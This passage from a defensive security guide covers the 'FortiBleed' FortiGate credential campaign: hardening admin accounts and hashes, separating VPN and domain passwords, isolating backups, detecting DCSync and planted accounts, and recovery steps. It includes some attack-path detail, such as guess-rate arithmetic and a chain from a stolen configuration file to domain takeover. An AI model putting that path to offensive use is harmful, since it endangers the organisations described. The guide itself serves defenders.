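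Fortinet advises against shared accounts, because the passwords are harder to change and nobody can tell from the logs who logged in. Each administrator should have a personal account with only the rights the job needs. Read-only accounts need the same protection as the others, since one was enough to copy the gas company's entire configuration.

Organisations that outsource this work should ask whether their provider uses the same login for other customers. WaterISAC's *Widespread “FortiBleed” Credential Exposure Campaign Affects Fortinet Firewalls and VPN Gateways* (2026), written for water utilities, says that those with outside technical support may need their provider's help to investigate and fix the problem.

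Accounts that attackers created need to be deleted, not just given a new password. Help Net Security's *What the Fortibleed campaign means for organizations running FortiGate firewalls* reports that FortiBleed's operators added administrator accounts to thousands of devices under harmless-looking names, such as "forticloud-sync", "forticloud-tech" and "Technical_support", the name of the account used against the gas company. An owner who finds such a name should first establish who created the account.

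This also casts doubt on part of SOCRadar's explanation for the leaked logins. SOCRadar classed several common usernames as built-in system accounts and concluded that most victims had never renamed default accounts or changed factory passwords. But some of the partly hidden usernames have the same first letters and length as the planted accounts, which changing factory passwords would not have removed.

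Limits on wrong guesses may help less than many owners expect. By default, a FortiGate locks an administrator's account for 60 seconds after three failures, which still allows about three guesses a minute. At that rate, a program could get through a list as long as FortiBleed's, with 3,639 logins, in about 20 hours, even if every guess were for the same account. Locking the account for five minutes after one failure would extend this to nearly 13 days, but an outsider could then keep the real administrator locked out by guessing wrong on purpose.

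To check that this step is complete, the owner should export the account list and match each account to a named person or known program. Every remaining account should have a password set after the review began.

### Why an upgrade can leave old password hashes behind

FortiGate firmware versions 7.2.11, 7.4.8 and 7.6.1 introduced PBKDF2 for storing administrators' passwords. PBKDF2 repeats the hashing many times, so each guess at a stolen hash takes much more computing than with SHA-256, the earlier method. Attackers can still crack a very weak password quickly.

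Installing the new version does not convert the existing hashes, because the firewall can't compute the new hash from the old one. It needs the password itself, which it receives only when the administrator logs in. satoh (2025) explained in *Enforcing PBKDF2 as hash function for administrator accounts in FortiOS* that every administrator therefore has to log in once after the upgrade. An account keeps its old hash until its owner logs in or an administrator with full rights sets a new password for it.

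Even after the login, the firewall by default keeps a hidden copy of the old hash so that the owner can return to earlier software. The copy appears only in a configuration backup made by an administrator with full rights. To remove it, the owner has to turn on "login-lockout-upon-weaker-encryption" in version 7.6 or "login-lockout-upon-downgrade" in 7.2 and 7.4. SOCRadar gave the 7.6 name for the older versions too, so some administrators may look for a setting they can't find.

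The owner can confirm the change by searching a new full-rights backup for "SH2". Old hashes begin with "SH2" and new ones with "PB2", so the search should find no administrator passwords.

Once the setting has removed the old hashes, administrators can't log in if someone installs software that doesn't support the new ones. *Unable to login with local administrator after upgrade* (ssavin, 2025) points out that some upgrades cause this problem. For example, version 7.4.7 lacks the new method, and the firewall treats a move from 7.2.11 to 7.4.7 as a downgrade. Upgrading to 7.4.8 instead avoids the problem.

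PBKDF2 does not protect the directory password and other secrets that the firewall must be able to read back. The firewall encrypts those with a shared key built into Fortinet's software unless the owner turns on a private key, which versions 7.6.1 and later generate at random. Someone who steals only the configuration file then can't decrypt these secrets with the shared key. An intruder with full rights might still be able to turn off the private key and export the file again.

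The private key also makes it harder to replace a failed firewall. A backup made with the key works only on a firewall that has the same key, so the owner has to turn the option off and make another backup before moving to a replacement. If the device is badly damaged, that may not be possible. According to ITPro, Fortinet said after FortiBleed that customers following best practices were already safe, but for this protection, following them meant turning on an option that could make recovery harder.

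### Keeping VPN passwords apart from Windows accounts

Separate passwords stop an intruder from using a stolen VPN login to get into the Windows network. AWS advised organisations to look for passwords reused between the VPN and Active Directory, and to give every account, especially domain administrator accounts, a unique password.

Fortinet's guidance partly conflicts with this advice. It recommends checking VPN logins against a central server, which avoids duplicate accounts and lets an organisation remove a departing employee's access in one place. But if that server is Active Directory, the VPN and Windows passwords are the same by design.

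Certificates are probably the best way to resolve this conflict, because there is no VPN password to reuse. An organisation that keeps central logins should at least require a second factor for the VPN. Separate VPN passwords are the simplest choice for a small firm, though employees may use the same password for both accounts unless the firm generates the VPN passwords.

The account that the firewall uses to search Active Directory needs more attention than any ordinary user's. Fortinet says it should not have full administrative access to the Windows server. It needs permission to look up users and very little else, and its password should be long, random and used nowhere else. The owner can also stop this and other ordinary accounts from enrolling new computers in the domain. One of the intruders SentinelOne investigated got a foothold by enrolling computers.

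Password reuse is hard to check because neither system displays the passwords. For the lookup account, the owner can set a new random password in both places instead. The account's rights are easier to check. It should not belong to any administrator group, and an attempt to log in to an ordinary server with it should fail.

The firewall's rules can limit the damage further. Fortinet recommends rules for named users and specific destinations instead of ones that allow everything. An accountant on the VPN may need the file server but has no reason to reach the backup server or the firewall's login page.

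### Protecting the backups

Isolated backups can keep an organisation running after an intruder has taken over its Windows domain. AWS advised separating backup servers from general network access, patching known flaws in the backup software, and keeping copies that nobody can change, even with administrative rights.

There are two main ways to make such copies. One is to disconnect them physically, for example by using disks or tapes that staff remove after each backup. This is cheap but depends on someone doing it every time. The other is to use storage that prevents copies from being changed or deleted until a set date. It runs unattended, but the owner has to make sure that an administrator can't shorten the period or delete the whole storage account.

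Organisations should keep copies for longer than an intruder might go unnoticed. VPN Central's *FortiGate attacks are giving intruders a fast path into enterprise networks* describes a SentinelOne case in which the intrusion probably began in late November 2025 and stayed undetected until February 2026. An organisation that kept copies for only two weeks would have had none from before the break-in.

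The backup server should also have its own administrator accounts, outside the Windows domain. Otherwise, whoever takes over the domain can log in to it. Anyone who can reach the locked copies can still read them, so they should be encrypted, with the key stored elsewhere. Even with these measures, attackers can still use stolen data for extortion.

Two tests will show whether the backup protection works. An administrator with the highest rights should try to delete a test backup, and the attempt should fail. Staff should also restore a server from a protected backup without using the main network's accounts.

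Copies of the firewall's configuration need similar care. FortiBleed's operators searched victims' shared folders for passwords in scripts and configuration files, so an old backup left there could expose the same secrets as a new export. Fortinet recommends encrypting these files and deleting any no longer needed.

### What software updates do and don't do

Updating a FortiGate doesn't change its existing passwords or stop someone who logs in with a correct one. A fully updated FortiGate with an open login page and a weak password would still have been vulnerable to this attacker.

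Updates help protect against intruders who bypass the login. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *FortiBleed leak of thousands of compromised credentials impacting Fortinet devices* (2026) told owners to check for fixes to three flaws, including the two that let an intruder forge a single sign-on. In January 2026, Fortinet responded to another flaw by centrally turning off sign-on through its cloud accounts for a day, then restoring it only for devices without the flaw.

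Closing the management interface also protects against some flaws before they are fixed. Fortinet's *Authentication bypass in administrative interface* covers an older flaw that let outsiders bypass the login and download the configuration. As a temporary remedy, owners could turn off the web login or limit the addresses that could reach it.

Automatic updates, on by default since version 7.6.1, don't cover everything either. They move a firewall to the latest release within its current line, for example from 7.6.1 to 7.6.2, but not from 7.4 to 7.6. Fortinet's advisory *Trusted hosts bypass via SSH* describes a flaw that could let a logged-in administrator get round the trusted-host limits. Version 7.6.4 fixed it, but owners of any 7.4 release had to move to a newer line, which automatic updates don't do.

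Updates repeatedly stopped this attacker inside the network, so backup software, storage devices and Windows servers belong on the same update schedule as the firewall.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm has 200 employees and one FortiGate. Years ago a contractor moved the firewall's login page to port 8443, where it is still open to the internet. A read-only support account has a guessable password. The firewall searches Active Directory with an account that can also use the VPN and has the same password as the domain administrator. The backup server belongs to the same Windows domain.

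The attacker can currently guess the support password, copy the configuration file and decrypt the directory password. With that password, the attacker can connect to the VPN, log in as domain administrator, copy every password hash and reach the backups, and no step in this sequence requires a new exploit.

Each row of the table adds one security measure. The last column gives a way an attacker could still get around all the measures up to that point, and the measure in the next row addresses it.

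| Measure added | Where the attack now stops | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Login page closed on every port | At the scan | An employee's leaked VPN password |
| Second factor on every administrator and VPN account | At the VPN login | An old VPN account that the firm overlooked |
| New passwords, unneeded accounts deleted | At the overlooked account, which no longer exists | A software flaw that exposes the configuration file and lets the intruder in |
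| Directory account with its own password and few rights | Inside the network, without a domain administrator's rights | Another weak password or an unpatched server |
| Isolated, unalterable backups | At the backups, after the intruder has taken over the domain | The sale or publication of stolen data |

Closing the standard port achieves nothing if the firm forgets 8443. If it then adds a second factor to the VPN but not to the administrator login, the attacker can still take the file and read the domain administrator's password. The VPN would refuse the connection, but it would be the firm's only barrier.

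The firm should therefore change the domain administrator's password on the day it closes the login page, without waiting for the fourth measure. The change takes minutes, and until the firm makes it, anyone who can read the firewall's configuration may be able to take control of the whole Windows network with a single login.

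## Checking for a breach and recovering from one

An intruder who logs in with a correct password looks much like a member of staff, so it usually takes several kinds of log to tell them apart. An organisation whose FortiGate login page was open to the internet should work in this order:

1. Save the logs and a copy of the current configuration.
2. Check the firewall for unknown accounts, changed rules and downloads of the configuration file.
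3. Check Active Directory for copied passwords, new computers and odd logins.
4. Check who has used the backup servers and the passwords stored on them.
5. Decide whether to clean the firewall or rebuild it.

An owner who finds a clear sign of an intruder should disconnect the firewall before finishing the checks. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC's advice to FortiBleed victims begins with isolating the device from both the internet and the internal network. The firewall should stay switched on because turning it off can destroy evidence.

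### Saving the logs

According to ventdrop's *FortiGate DFIR Notes*, a FortiGate with a disk keeps its logs for only seven days by default. Some models have no disk and lose their logs whenever they restart. SOCRadar advises restarting a suspect firewall to clear anything an intruder left in its memory, but on those models this would also clear the logs, so the owner has to copy them first.

When Amazon published its report on 20 February, a firewall with the default setting of seven days had logs going back to 13 February, which covered only six of the campaign's 39 days. Covering the whole campaign would have required 40 days of logs. Missing logs hampered both of SentinelOne's FortiGate investigations, and the company recommends keeping at least 14 days of logs, preferably 60 to 90, and sending copies to a separate system, where an intruder on the firewall can't delete them.

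Fortinet's support staff can check the firewall's own files. HarmSidh, a Fortinet employee, describes scripts that list each file with its digital fingerprint, so that support can look for any that don't belong. This check also has to happen before a reset.

Many owners will find that the logs from the relevant weeks no longer exist, so they will have to judge by the firewall's exposure alone. If the login page was open to the internet, the password was weak or reused, and there was no second factor, it is safest to assume that someone copied the configuration file. AWS similarly advised owners to change VPN passwords on any firewall whose management interface "was or may have been internet-accessible".

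### Why Amazon's two addresses prove little

Searching the logs for the two internet addresses in Amazon's report is quick and worth doing, but neither a match nor the lack of one is conclusive. One of the machines scanned the internet for FortiGates, so it probably contacted many firewalls that the attacker never entered. A rejected login from that address shows only that the firewall was a target. A successful administrator login from either address between 11 January and 18 February would be strong evidence of a break-in. Later matches mean less, since hosting companies rent the same address to one customer after another.

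Finding neither address is weak evidence of safety. The logs may have expired, and the attacker may have used other machines or sold the passwords to someone who connected from elsewhere. FortiGates also don't record the traffic passing through them unless an administrator turns on logging for each rule.

IP addresses can be misleading. In FortiBleed, Beaumont listed six from which someone had exported victims' configurations. One belonged to Fortinet's own network, and he could not explain why. An owner who trusted connections from Fortinet would have missed that export, but blocking the address might have cut off a legitimate service.

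AWS recommended looking for suspicious behaviour, such as unusual VPN logins, unexpected copying of Active Directory data and movement from VPN addresses to other machines, because an attacker can rent a new IP address in minutes but still has to log in, find the servers and steal more passwords. Administrators do similar things every day, though, so an organisation needs to know what is normal on its own network before it can spot anything unusual.

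### Signs on the firewall

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator account nobody recognises | A contractor or service provider created it | Find out when and from which address, then ask them |
| A new rule that lets all traffic through | A technician was testing and forgot to remove it | Look for a matching work request |
| A download of the configuration file | A scheduled backup or management program | A routine backup comes from the same account and address at the same hour |
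| A VPN login from an odd place | An employee is travelling or using a phone network | Ask the employee, and check what the session connected to |

An account's name doesn't reliably show who created it, because intruders pick harmless-looking names. In one of SentinelOne's cases, the intruder created an account called "support" and used it to add four firewall rules that allowed traffic between all parts of the network. After that, only a little traffic passed through the rules, as if someone was checking from time to time that they still worked.

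The most important event to look for is a download of the configuration file, which a FortiGate records in its system event log with the name of the account. Beaumont found downloads by both administrator accounts and accounts that programs use to control the firewall, so the owner has to check both kinds. A contributor to Fortinet's customer forum, christian_89_, also suggests looking for automated scripts on the firewall that nobody in the organisation created.

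The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Credential Compromise of FortiGate Devices ("FortiBleed")* (2026) recommends comparing the current configuration with a known good copy. This is an effective way to find planted accounts and rules, but it can't reveal a theft. The two configurations would match if the intruder had only a read-only account, as at the industrial gas company.

### Signs in Active Directory

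Windows event 4662 records that an account performed an operation on an Active Directory object. Domain controllers generate it both during ordinary replication and during a DCSync attack. A replication request from a machine that is not a domain controller is a sign of the attack.

The event is missing from many organisations' logs because Windows records it only if the right auditing policy is turned on. Elastic's *FirstTime Seen Account Performing DCSync* (2022), a detection rule with instructions for investigators, explains which policy that is. It also explains how to find the source of a request by matching the event with the network login (event 4624) that has the same login number.

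The most common innocent cause is probably the Microsoft program, formerly called Azure AD Connect, that copies accounts to Microsoft's cloud service. It often runs on an ordinary server under an account whose name begins with "MSOL_". In the Microsoft forum discussion *AD Connect MSOL_ User + Suspected DCSync Attack*, an administrator reports that such an account set off Microsoft's alarm. Some other companies' products also copy the directory.

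Elastic's rule handles these cases by ignoring computer accounts and accounts whose names begin with "MSOL_". It raises an alarm only when an account requests replication for the first time in 15 days. This produces fewer alarms, but the rule would miss an intruder who took over the synchronisation account. A small organisation can do better by listing the addresses of its domain controllers and synchronisation server and investigating requests from anywhere else.

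The hashes may have been stolen even if the log contains no suspicious 4662 events. One intruder described by SentinelOne took them from a snapshot of a domain controller's disk, which involves no replication request.

Remote administration from VPN addresses is another useful sign. A VPN gateway gives each connected user an internal address from a reserved range, so server logins from that range came through the VPN. Administrators working from home produce the same records, so the owner should compare the account used for each login with the VPN user who held the address at the time. An administrator's login on a server is suspicious if it came from an accountant's VPN session. If administrators always go through an intermediate server, any direct login from the VPN range is suspicious.

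The account that the firewall uses to look up users is worth a separate search because it should do little else. A login to this account from any address other than the firewall's is a strong warning sign. So is event 4741, which records the creation of a computer account, if it lists the lookup account as the creator. SentinelOne treats several unexpected computer accounts created by the lookup account as confirmation of a breach, but new computers enrolled by the help desk are normal.

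Failed logins from the firewall's own address are harder to interpret. In a SentinelOne case, they came from an intruder spraying passwords across the internal network. But if the firewall checks VPN logins against Active Directory, they can also come from outsiders guessing VPN passwords or employees who have forgotten theirs.

AWS also advised looking for scheduled tasks with names that resemble those of Windows services. Much legitimate software creates such tasks to update itself, so the owner has to check which program each task starts.

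### Signs on the backup servers

Backup software normally reads its stored passwords whenever it logs in to a server to copy it. Access to those passwords is abnormal if it comes from a person's account or an unfamiliar program, or happens when no backup is running. AWS also recommended watching backup servers for unauthorised loading of modules for PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool. Backup administrators use PowerShell too, but they should be able to identify their own scripts.

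The owner should also look for deleted backups, cancelled backup jobs and shortened storage periods. If the backup server belonged to a Windows domain that an intruder controlled, its passwords need changing even if the logs show no sign of a breach, because an intruder with domain administrator rights could have read the passwords and then removed the traces.

### What to change after the configuration file is stolen

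Changing only the firewall administrator's password is not enough, because the attacker no longer needs it. Suppose the firm with 200 employees in the earlier example changes only the password of its read-only support account. The attacker's copy of the file still contains the lookup account's password, which is also the domain administrator's, so the attacker can still take over the Windows network. Changing the support account's password also doesn't remove any account or rule that an intruder has added.

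The table combines the advice of AWS, christian_89_ and srajapratap, a Fortinet employee who wrote the company's recovery instructions.

| Secret in the file | What a thief could do with it | Where to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator passwords | Control the firewall | On the firewall |
| VPN passwords | Connect as an employee | On the firewall, and anywhere the employee reused them |
| Directory account's password | Log in to Active Directory | In Active Directory and on the firewall |
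| RADIUS secret, shared with a central login server | Interfere with login checks | On the login server and on the firewall |
| Site-to-site VPN keys | Pose as one of the linked offices | On the firewalls at both ends |
| Certificates and their private keys | Pose as the firewall or a user | Replace them, and revoke the old ones |
| Keys for programs that control the firewall | Change settings without a password | On the firewall and in each program |

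Site-to-site keys are easy to overlook because nobody logs in with them. The firewalls at the two sites often authenticate each other with a single shared key. If the breached office deletes the link or replaces its firewall, the other office's firewall may still accept the stolen key. If that firewall belongs to a supplier or customer, the breached organisation has to tell them about the theft.

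Some of the information in the file can't be changed so easily. The attacker will still know the network's layout and the firewall's rules, and few organisations will rebuild their network for that reason alone. Strong passwords and up-to-date servers matter more once an outsider has this information.

Official advice differs on when to make these changes. CISA says to end all sessions and reset passwords first, while srajapratap starts with a trusted configuration and resets passwords afterwards. CISA's order shuts an intruder out sooner, but an intruder who still controls the firewall can steal the new passwords, as FortiBleed's operators did by recording traffic. Disconnecting the firewall first largely resolves the conflict. An owner who can't disconnect it should end all sessions and change the most powerful passwords at once, then change them again once the firewall is clean.

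### Cleaning or rebuilding the firewall

Cleaning means keeping the existing installation and removing whatever an intruder may have added. A factory reset erases the configuration, and the owner then sets the firewall up again. Kevin Beaumont's advice to owners who found their firewalls on a FortiBleed list, as Help Net Security reported it, was to disconnect and rebuild them. For those who couldn't, he recommended:

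- deleting every administrator account and creating new ones with a second factor;
- installing the latest software;
- searching the settings and logs for an intruder's changes;
- changing the site-to-site VPN keys or certificates at both ends.

Deleting every account is safer than deleting only the unfamiliar ones, because an intruder may be using a genuine account or one with a convincing name.

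Fortinet's position is milder. According to srajapratap, a device is not compromised just because someone knows its configuration, and changing the configuration can solve the problem. This is reasonable if the intruder had read-only access, but riskier if they had full rights, because the owner then has to find every change they made, whereas a reset removes them all.

Cleaning is justified if logs stored outside the firewall cover the whole period of exposure and show no unexplained login with full rights, and the settings match a copy from before the exposure. If any of these conditions isn't met, a factory reset is better. The Government of Bermuda's *Government Issues Cybersecurity Alert on Fortinet Device Credential Compromise* sets a similar threshold, telling owners who find unknown accounts, unauthorised changes or suspicious logins not to rely on new passwords alone. Before FortiBleed,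 NCSC's *Critical risk to unpatched Fortinet devices from CVE-2018-13379* (2021) told owners who had not installed the 2019 updates to take their devices out of service, reset them and configure them again.

A reset may not be enough if an intruder has altered the firewall's software. CERT.at (2025) described intruders who used software flaws to place a hidden link on FortiGates that let them keep reading the configuration. Fortinet's updates fixed the flaws but didn't remove the link, which was on up to 840 devices in Austria at the peak. srajapratap describes reformatting the device and reinstalling FortiOS in the rare cases where the software is damaged or altered.

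Amazon did not report that the attacker had altered any firewall's software, so a reset would probably have been enough for this campaign's victims. Beaumont also suggested replacing a device after a suspicious administrator login, in case the intruder had changed its settings. Replacement seems excessive if a reset would remove the changes, but it makes sense if the device fails Fortinet's checks or the firm can't tolerate a long interruption.

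After a reset, the owner can type in the settings again or restore them from a backup. A backup made after the break-in may contain the intruder's accounts and rules. Even a clean backup contains the old passwords and may contain the setting that left the login page open. The owner should correct these before reconnecting the firewall. Fortinet's *Configuration backups and reset* warns that an ordinary backup leaves out certain certificates that the firewall generated for itself. After a theft it is better to create new ones, though employees' computers must then be set to trust them.

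### Avoiding a lockout

The FortiBleed advisory that Greig reported mentions the danger that intruders could lock owners out of their firewalls. An owner who is locked out may have to reset the firewall without being able to save its logs or settings, which is another reason to keep copies of both elsewhere.

Owners can also lock themselves out. Anyone following Beaumont's advice to delete all existing administrator accounts should first create a new one, give it full rights and test it. An administrator who works through the firewall's own VPN will lose the connection when the firewall goes offline, so someone has to be on site with a cable to connect directly to it.

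Since versions 7.4.0, 7.2.5, 7.0.12 and 6.4.13, a FortiGate will not start if it detects that its software has been altered. This protects the owner from running a tampered firewall but could leave an office without a connection, so it is wise to have a spare ready before restarting. The check covers only the software, so a firewall with an extra administrator account would start normally.

### Restoring from backups

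An organisation whose attacker only copied data may not need to restore any servers. Amazon reported no encrypted or deleted files in this campaign, so for most of its victims the main work was probably changing passwords. Servers need restoring when an intruder has encrypted or deleted data, or has changed the servers in ways nobody can trace.

Staff should choose a backup made before the earliest sign of the intruder, because later ones may not be safe, and restore it on a network with no connection to the internet or the affected machines. If recent documents exist only in later backups, staff can scan those files and recover them separately, without restoring the programs and settings from the same date.

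A sensible order is:

1. the backup system, with new passwords, so that the intruder can't interfere with the rest;
2. one domain controller, while all the old ones are switched off;
3. new passwords for the whole domain, and new domain controllers copied from the restored one;
4. the servers that the organisation needs most, then the others;
5. the connection to the internet, through the rebuilt firewall.

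The old domain controllers have to be off because they would otherwise copy their current data, including any account the attacker created, to the restored machine. Passwords have to be changed after the restoration because an old copy of Active Directory brings back the old passwords, many of which the attacker may have. The KRBTGT password has to be reset twice because Windows accepts tickets made with either the current password or the previous one. Leaving several hours between the resets avoids cutting off legitimate users, though an organisation that has already taken its network offline has less reason to wait.

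### Signs that recovery is incomplete

Any of the following means that the work is unfinished:

- The old password of the lookup account, or of any VPN user, still works somewhere.
- A VPN or administrator session that began before the passwords changed is still open.
- The firewall at the other end of a site-to-site link still accepts the old key.
- Someone downloads the configuration file again and nobody can say why.
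- An administrator account, a computer in the domain or a scheduled task still has no known owner.
- KRBTGT has had only one reset.
- Another internet-facing device still uses a password that was stored on the breached firewall.

In some badly configured Windows networks, an ordinary user can obtain a certificate in an administrator's name and use it to log in as that administrator. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such a certificate keeps working after the administrator changes their password, until it expires or someone revokes it, and that organisations responding to a breach don't always revoke certificates. Staff can look for such certificates by listing those issued for logging in and checking whether each one names the person who requested it.

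A few quiet weeks after recovery are weak evidence that the intruder is gone. The intruder behind the "support" account did very little for about two months before becoming active again, so an organisation that stopped monitoring after one month would have missed the later activity.
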